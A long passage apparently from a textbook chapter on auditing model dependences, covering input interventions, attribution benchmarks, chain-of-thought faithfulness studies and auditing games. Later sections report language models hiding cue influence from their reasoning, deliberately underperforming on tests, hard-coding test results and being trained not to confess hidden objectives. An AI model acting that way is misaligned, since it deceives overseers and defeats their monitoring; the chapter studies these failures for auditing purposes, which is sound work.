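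After these edits, the model still answered only "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from it breaking down. But the gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). Most flips went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate, so the edits did not make it honest.

Whether interventions confirm what probes suggest can vary from model to model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models with informative probes. Editing a single direction had the expected selective effect in one model, but editing either one direction or 16 had no significant selective effect in the other.

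### Changing the input across a dataset

Auditors without access to a model's activations can intervene on its inputs by removing a feature, inserting it, or swapping one value for another. A single flipped output proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere. To estimate how often the feature matters, auditors edit a random sample and report the share of outputs that flip, with a confidence interval. If switching 400 loan applications between flagged and unflagged postcodes changes 100 decisions, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%. If no decisions change, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75%.

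Removal and insertion answer different questions, so she should report them separately. Removing tags from horse photographs shows how many of the model's correct answers need the tag. Adding tags to other photographs shows how easily the tag alone can produce the label "horse". Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a *spurious score* for insertion:

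$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x^{+c}$ is the input with cue $c$ added and $j$ is the class that goes with the cue in the training data. If a model labels 200 untagged photographs as something other than a horse, and a tag changes the label to "horse" for 170 of them, the score is 0.85.

An edit can change more than the auditor intended. A grey box over a tag is a new object, a pasted tag may have unusually sharp edges, and a sentence with a missing word may be ungrammatical. The model may be responding to any of these. One safeguard is a placebo edit of the same size. If covering the tag flips 30% of outputs and covering an equally large area in another corner flips 25%, most of the effect is not due to the tag. Auditors can also try several ways of removing the feature, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the padding around aeroplanes.

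A removal test can also miss a dependence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if either of two features is enough for an output, removing just one changes nothing. For example, a model might call a picture "horse" if it contains either a tag or a hurdle. If a picture contains both, the auditor would have to remove both to see an effect.

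Text is especially difficult to edit for these tests because removing a word often changes the right answer. In the training data for one test of logical inference, sentence pairs containing "never" are disproportionately contradictions. But deleting "never" may remove the contradiction itself, in which case the model should change its answer. *UNMASK* has one language model rewrite each example without the suspicious feature while preserving the logical relationship between the sentences. A program checks that the feature is gone, and another language model checks that the relationship is the same. If either check fails, the first model tries again. *UNMASK* then calculates the average change in the probability of the label associated with the feature, with a 95% interval.

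The method confirmed nine of ten suspected features for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same examples. RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for "contradiction" that BERT used. For classifiers of film reviews, the method confirmed none of the suspected features. When an example contains several suspected features, the default procedure removes them together, so an effect credited to one may partly belong to another. The average change can also hide opposite effects, so an auditor should report the share of flipped outputs too.

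### Accuracy by subgroup

If the auditor can't edit the inputs, she can compare the model's accuracy on naturally occurring cases with and without the cue. A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, most of the waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land. The two types of bird and two types of background make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

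$$\min_g P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big).$$

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test pictures show birds in front of their usual background, and a model gets 98% of them right. The other 50 are 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water, and the model gets 40% of each group right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

With only 25 pictures in each of the small groups, the 95% interval for that 40% runs from about 23% to 59%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that such shortages made validation data unreliable for choosing between models. Taking the minimum accuracy over many small groups also exaggerates the problem, because the lowest score is partly due to chance. For a classifier of toxic comments, *UNMASK* reports the minimum over 16 groups, defined by two labels and eight demographic identities.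 A repair method using its automatically generated groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with groups that people had labelled.

Low accuracy in one group doesn't establish why the model does worse there. A model might misclassify waterbirds on land because it relies on the background, or because those birds are smaller in the picture or belong to less familiar species. Putting the same bird in front of a different background would separate these explanations. Equal accuracy across groups doesn't rule out dependence, since a feature can change many decisions without affecting the error rate.

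If every waterbird in the training data appears in front of water, the model can learn to predict the label from either the bird or the background. Test data with the same perfect correlation cannot show which one it uses. The auditor has to find pictures that break the pattern, or make them by swapping backgrounds.

### Whether attributions predict measured effects

Attributions would save time if they could predict the results of interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether they can in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, using film reviews and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two probes, one linear and the other a small neural network, to predict a review's sentiment from the features, then scored the features' contributions to the probes' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. To find a feature's effect on the language model,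 they set the feature to zero (*ablation*) or increased it (*steering*) and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

For the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers steered each feature, the importance scores correlated with the size of the effect at no more than 0.28, and their correlations with its direction were slightly negative and not significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because they may share the same errors.

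Part of the mismatch may come from the probes, because the attributions explained the probes' outputs while the interventions measured the language model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues found that a probe can rely on features the language model doesn't use. An auditor who explains a probe instead of the model may therefore identify features the model doesn't depend on.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared each sentence's own SHAP scores with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they correlated each set of scores with the effects of ablation in that sentence.

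| Probe and comparison | Sentence's own scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, size of effect, all features tested | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, size of effect, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear, direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, size of effect, all features tested | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network, size of effect, active features only | 0.08 | 0.37 |
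| Neural network, direction, active features only | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Among features active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores predict the size of an effect no better than average scores do for the linear probe, and worse for the neural network. They look much better when inactive features are included, because many features with high average scores are inactive in any one sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The sentence's own scores do predict the direction of an effect better, but their correlations with the measured effects are only 0.14 and 0.09. An auditor who needs to know which way a feature pushes the output should measure its effect directly.

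In a final test, the researchers edited 100 pairs of sentences so they would know the cause of any change. They either deleted the only sentiment word or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful". They checked whether the attributions ranked features that had changed above features chosen at random. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing. Deletions did affect the language model, whose output moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too small to detect. An attribution may therefore fail to show that a model's output depends on something being absent.

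The study covered only one model, one layer and one task. None of the correlations between attributions and effects held in a stricter analysis of ten random samples of 20 features, so even the modest positive results are uncertain.

### Practising on models with planted dependences

Before relying on a method, an auditor can test it on models whose dependences she already knows. She trains some models to rely on a planted cue and others not to, then has a reviewer apply the method without knowing which models are which. The results show how often the method detects a real dependence and how often it raises a false alarm.

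Adding a cue to the training data does not guarantee that the model will use it, because the original features may be sufficient. Zhou and colleagues solved this by also changing the labels. They kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture with one of the new labels. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

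$$\max(r, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original picture is useless, so a classifier without the cue can only guess. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore rely almost entirely on the cue.

They trained 100 such models on photographs of similar bird species, with cues including watermarks, blurring and changes in brightness. For the 70 models with over 95% accuracy, a correct heatmap would have placed nearly all its score on the area where the cue could appear. None of the five heatmap methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the score in areas that covered 40% of the picture. The heatmaps were often better at showing a watermark's presence than its absence, although both were equally informative to the model. This matches the difference between insertions and deletions in GPT-2 Small.

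Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, a classifier could only learn to predict them from the articles, and it did so with over 97% accuracy. The articles received 8.6% of its attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words, so anyone who read the weights as an explanation, as some researchers do, would have missed the classifier's dependence on articles. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" like this before every analysis of a real model.

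Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case where the reviewer does not know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class in sets of hand x-rays, knee x-rays and dog photographs. They classified a model as relying on a cue if its spurious score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue. They then compared heatmaps on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

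On hand x-rays with a tag, the tag-reliant model's heatmaps matched the ideal heatmap with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But a normal model's heatmaps also matched it at 0.46 to 0.61, so the tag could stand out even when the model ignored it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, with fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

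An auditor's sample may not include any examples with the cue, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On untagged hand x-rays, three of the four heatmap methods gave noticeably different results for the tag-reliant and normal models (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39), but that difference would be of little use to someone who has only one model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explainers may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

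Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a model before. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
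| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but didn't lead them to reject it. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. An explanation seems to work better for checking a specific suspicion than for finding a shortcut nobody has thought of.

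Other tests vary what the auditor plants and how often. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compared pairs of models whose relative feature importance was known, and found that some attribution methods were more prone to false positives than others. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic data and models so that the auditor fully controls the right answer, but this makes the test less realistic. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) placed a small patch on different shares of the dog pictures in a training set, including 0%, 5%, 85% and 95%. As the share rose, the model mistook more patched ships for dogs, and the paper's attribution method assigned more of its score to the patch. Varying the share can show how strong a dependence must be before a method detects it.

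The two error rates help the auditor interpret a result on a real model. Suppose a method finds the planted shortcut in 14 of 20 models and raises a false alarm on 6 of 20 clean ones. If one in ten real models has such a shortcut, only about 21% of the models it flags will actually have one:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21.$$

She should therefore follow up a positive result by changing the input. Among the models that the method clears, about 5% would still have the shortcut. The true figure is probably higher, because planted cues tend to be simpler and stronger than accidental ones. A detection rate for hospital tags is also weak evidence of how well the method detects blur, so she should plant cues that resemble the ones she is worried about.

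## From single prompts to general claims about a language model

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a large language model that reads each applicant's whole file, including letters and notes from branch staff, and writes a decision with reasons. The auditor no longer has a postcode column to shuffle. One letter gives an address, another mentions a local school, and the model could respond to either, or to the spelling. Nobody can list all the features of such a file in advance. The population of inputs is also open-ended, because any change to the bank's instructions alters every prompt. The same prompt can also produce different answers across runs, so the auditor has to run each version several times to tell whether an edit changed the answer.

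Unlike the old model, many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. This serves as a local explanation of that answer. An auditor could read a thousand of them and count how many mention postcode, but the count would only describe what the model writes, which may not match what its answers depend on.

A model's explanation of its output can omit something the output depends on. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of trials, age in 62% and gender in none. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. The model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations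 still never mentioned gender.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion from a supposed authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the cues. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

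Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the answer changed to the hinted one in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. (A sixth hint, which reordered the options, rarely changed the answer and had no text to acknowledge.) The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those 10,276 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

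The table shows the rates for each hint under two ways of judging the same texts. In the first, a language model decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second accepted any text with a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint says | Judge looks for reliance | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
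| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The choice of judge can change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the phrase search (98.9%) and seventh under the stricter judge (68.3%). In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% from three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases.

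The overall rate also depends on the mix of hints, because hints that change more answers count for more. Weighting every kind of hint equally would lower the rate from 69.7% to 63.3%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 2025 figure, probably because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. An auditor who reports a model's admission rate should therefore also name the hints and the judge.

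Someone who reads only the final answers will see far fewer admissions. A rough keyword search by Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Where the cue is, and how hard it is to use

A language model that works as an agent also reads emails, documents and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether a cue's location affects how often the model's chain of thought discloses the cue's influence. The cues revealed a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The model then answered a question on which that preference could sway it, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message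 or in a tool's output, such as email search results. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

They counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. They also asked for more than a mention, since a chain of thought can note the user's politics and never state that the answer will follow them. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision to do so, the share of all cases with unadmitted influence is

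$$U = F(1-V).$$

A model that follows half of all cues and acknowledges this in 80% of those cases has $U = 0.10$. A model that follows a fifth of all cues and acknowledges this in 40% of those cases has $U = 0.12$, which is slightly worse.

All 15 models admitted the influence less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The cue's wording was identical in both places, so it cannot explain the gap. A system prompt warning about monitoring changed the gap by at most 7 points. A second judge gave higher admission rates for every model but found the same differences between conditions, which suggests that comparisons are more reliable than absolute rates.

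If the bank tests the model with hints placed in the instructions, it could therefore badly overestimate how often the model's output would mention that it used an address from an attached letter.

How hard the cue is to use also matters. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared hints that state an answer with hints that require a calculation, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4". Counting from A = 0, this is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, which gives C. The test covered 11 models from six families, including recent ones, and used only questions that a model could usually answer without help. When the hint stated an answer, models chose that answer without acknowledging the hint more often than they chose it with no hint. The excess was 3 percentage points for two of the models and 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points.

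This supports the view that a chain of thought is more informative when the model needs it to work something out. But part of the drop may instead have occurred because models followed the harder hints less often. Some models could also solve the harder hints without writing anything down, though they usually wrote out the working anyway. Dhoot warns that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against monitors. Many of the dependences an auditor worries about resemble the simple hints. A rule such as "Refuse applicants from this postcode" takes no working out, so a model can follow it without writing anything down.

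### Whether an omission makes the explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint does not by itself make a chain of thought unfaithful. A short text cannot record everything in a computation spread over billions of parameters, so it may be true but incomplete. In their hint experiment on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the usual test because they did not mention the hint. Replacing each failed chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so some of the failed chains had affected the output.

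They also generated many responses to each prompt and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model with 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra responses made little difference.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If every response independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be

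$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81,$$

although a person who read a single response would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. The objection does matter for the charge that models misrepresent their reasoning. It gives no help to an auditor who wants to claim absence, because an incomplete explanation can omit postcode just as easily as a false one.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

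Hint experiments only cover cues that someone has planted. Matton and colleagues developed a method for the ordinary content of a question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and assigns each one to a broad category, such as "identity" or "behaviour".
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest left alone.
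3. The model under study answers each version 50 times.
4. The researchers estimate how much each edit shifts the distribution of answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
5. They calculate how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.
6. They correlate the effects with the rates of mention. A high correlation means that the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter most.

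The causal effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the edited question and $Y$ is the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If an edit changes the split between two answers from 90–10 to 50–50, it is 0.51.

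Fifty answers give a noisy estimate for one question, so the method pools information with a *hierarchical model*. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size across the dataset, though perhaps in different directions. As a simplified example, suppose the estimated effect of gender is 0.6 for one question, while identity concepts elsewhere average 0.2. If the two figures are equally reliable, the pooled estimate is 0.4. A second hierarchical model pools the correlations in the same way and produces one score for each question and one for the dataset. Pooling makes the dataset score more stable, but it could understate the effect of a concept that matters a great deal in only one or two questions.

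One of the questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One man asks for help with measurements, and the other checks the oven. The model has to say which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
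| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous as before. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered a safety measure that the explanations left out. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, and was also more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when he was the rich one.

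GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34, although GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned wealth either. The correlation can therefore be high even when explanations leave out something important. Across 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the 90% intervals were wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5, for instance) and overlapped. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. On one of the medical questions, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept.

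The list of what the explanations leave out is more useful to an auditor than the score. But by the rule of three, a sample of 30 questions can miss a pattern that affects up to about 10% of the dataset.

### Searching for reasons that go unmentioned

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search on a larger scale. A language model reads 30 inputs from a dataset and suggests concepts that might sway decisions. For each concept, the software writes two versions of an input, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes it, and compares the tested model's decisions. Among the pairs where the decisions differ, if the model cites the concept in its reasoning in more than 30%, the software drops that concept. It tests the rest on progressively larger samples, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of concepts.

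The study covered seven models and used hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications. On the loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version of the application and an acceptable risk in the other. In hiring, several models favoured women or candidates with names associated with Black Americans by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and QwQ-32B favoured candidates with better Spanish.

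These are global claims about dependence, each with a population, a direction and a size. The size is a net figure. Suppose the religious sentence turned 220 refusals into approvals and 128 approvals into refusals. The net effect would be 92 applications in 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points, although 348 decisions had changed. Some of those changes would be due to chance, because the model answered each version only once, so an auditor should compare their number with the number of changes between repeated runs of the same prompt.

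The search can also overlook rare concepts. If the 30 inputs were drawn at random, a concept found in 1% of applications would appear in none of them 74% of the time, and the language model would have to propose it without an example.

### Merging local rules into a policy

Companies increasingly use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) proposed GloVE, a method that turns explanations of single verdicts into a list of rules describing how the judge decides in general.

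Each local explanation gives reasons for and against a verdict. For example, one judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation was that the request was harmful *because of* "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A separate language model suggests these concepts. LIME finds the words that most influenced the verdict, and another language model discards any concepts those words do not support.

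GloVE then links the concepts that appear in the same explanation and repeatedly merges similar ones. For each group of similar concepts, a language model proposes several labels, and a fact-checking program picks the label that follows from the most concepts in the group. The merged concept keeps all the links of the concepts in its group. At the end, each concept becomes a rule of the form "harmful if $u$, despite $v_1$ or $v_2$".

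Keeping all the links can produce rules that go beyond the evidence. Suppose one local explanation contains "weapon request despite video game" and another contains "poison request despite cooking". If GloVE merges weapons and poisons into "dangerous items", the new rule also covers poison in a video game, which neither explanation covered. The rules also don't include how many cases they came from, so they can't be used to show how common a pattern is.

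Gajcin and colleagues checked how often the rules' verdicts matched the judge's. Agreement ranged from 57% to 98% across two judges and seven datasets. The highest figures are the least informative, because datasets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labeled every request harmful would agree with the judge nearly as often. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, agreement was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

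Even faithful rules may not help people much. Eighteen employees of the researchers' company tried to predict one judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older method based on single words. GloVE's checks also involve no intervention, and establish only that a concept matches words LIME identifies as important.

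### Tracing the computation on one prompt

An *attribution graph* is a map of the internal steps that lead from one prompt to one output. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. It works as follows:

1. Replace the parts of the network that are hardest to interpret with *transcoders*, which imitate those parts using features much like those of a sparse autoencoder.
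2. Add an error term equal to whatever the transcoders get wrong on this prompt, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output.
3. Freeze the remaining nonlinear parts, including the pattern of attention between words, at their values on this prompt. The effects of features on one another then simply add up.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output. These effects are the links of the graph.
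5. Remove the weak links, then group and name the features that remain.

Steps 2 and 3 make the graph a local explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the replacement matches the original model only on the given input, because the error terms are computed for that input. Suppose part of the network outputs 10 on one prompt and its transcoder outputs 8, so the error term is 2. On another prompt, the true output is 7 and the transcoder again gives 8. With the old error term, the replacement would output 10 instead of 7. Because attention is frozen, the graph also cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

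In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step on that prompt.

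The researchers also reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. These cases therefore prove that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The model's computation may well be unusually tidy on prompts with readable graphs, so we can't assume that the quarter that worked is representative of the rest.

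Labour is one obstacle to using a fairer sample. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces this work by grouping features automatically. According to a summary titled *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the software measures how each feature responds to other prompts in which the concepts vary, then groups features that respond alike. When the author swapped one place for another, early and late layers differed in which features carried over. This is direct evidence of how far a graph generalises, but it comes from only two graphs, both about capitals.

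*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do the grouping and naming. This makes it feasible to search large numbers of graphs without choosing the cases by hand. An auditor could eventually draw 200 prompts at random, count the graphs that contain a given intermediate step, and report the share with a confidence interval. The method is not ready for that yet, because its tests covered only one model, 15 reference graphs and a simple task about capitals, and the grouping ignores where in the network and in the prompt each feature is active.

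### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who do not know what it is try to describe it. A correct description is a global claim, and the researchers can check it because they know what behaviour they trained into the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward system. In the other, auditors who could only send prompts and read the responses failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

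Human auditors cannot repeat an audit afresh, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigates 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. Each investigation is limited to a fixed amount of text. The agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

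The agent could always chat with the model, and most runs gave it one extra tool. Three of these tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. In *text completion* it continues a raw document, in *user sampling* it writes the user's next message, and in *prefilling* it has to continue from an opening the agent chose.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
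| Text completion, with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the first three tools were no better than chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The helper model helped by trying many different prompts, which suggests that breadth of sampling mattered more than which tool the agent used.

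User sampling, in which a model writes messages in the user's place, was decisive in exposing a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated staff of different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another, but rarely found it through chat alone.

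Tools that examine the model's internals were less successful overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. In one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Text completion and prefilling with a helper model each reached 15.

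Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could get the right evidence from a tool and still not reach the right claim. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

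Success rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the models were trained, averaging 51.3% across all the tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

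These rates are too high in one respect, because they allow ten guesses and an auditor reporting to a regulator could not submit that many. Like planted shortcuts, these behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate. False alarms are a real problem, because models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

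## What a collection of local explanations can prove

An auditor can't always run the model herself. The bank may treat it as a trade secret and hand over only its past decisions, each with an explanation. The bank is then the *provider*, the party that owns the model and supplies its explanations. It would probably prefer explanations that never mention postcode. Several theorems limit what the auditor can infer from such a collection.

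### Checking explanations against other decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases an outsider needs in order to check whether the explanations match the model. They treat a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around the input $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple rule that should give the same outputs as the model $f$ inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains every input that meets the anchor's conditions, and the rule gives them all the same output as $x$. A gradient or LIME explanation implies a small neighbourhood in which a linear rule approximates the model. The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores don't specify a region or a rule.

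The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of its region on which the rule is wrong:

$$L(x) = P\big(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big),$$

where $x'$ is a random member of the population. The *explainability loss* is the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$, a threshold the auditor chooses:

$$L_\gamma = P\big(L(x) \ge \gamma\big).$$

A provider could get a perfect score by shrinking every region to a single applicant, but such explanations would be worthless. Region size therefore matters too. The *locality* $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

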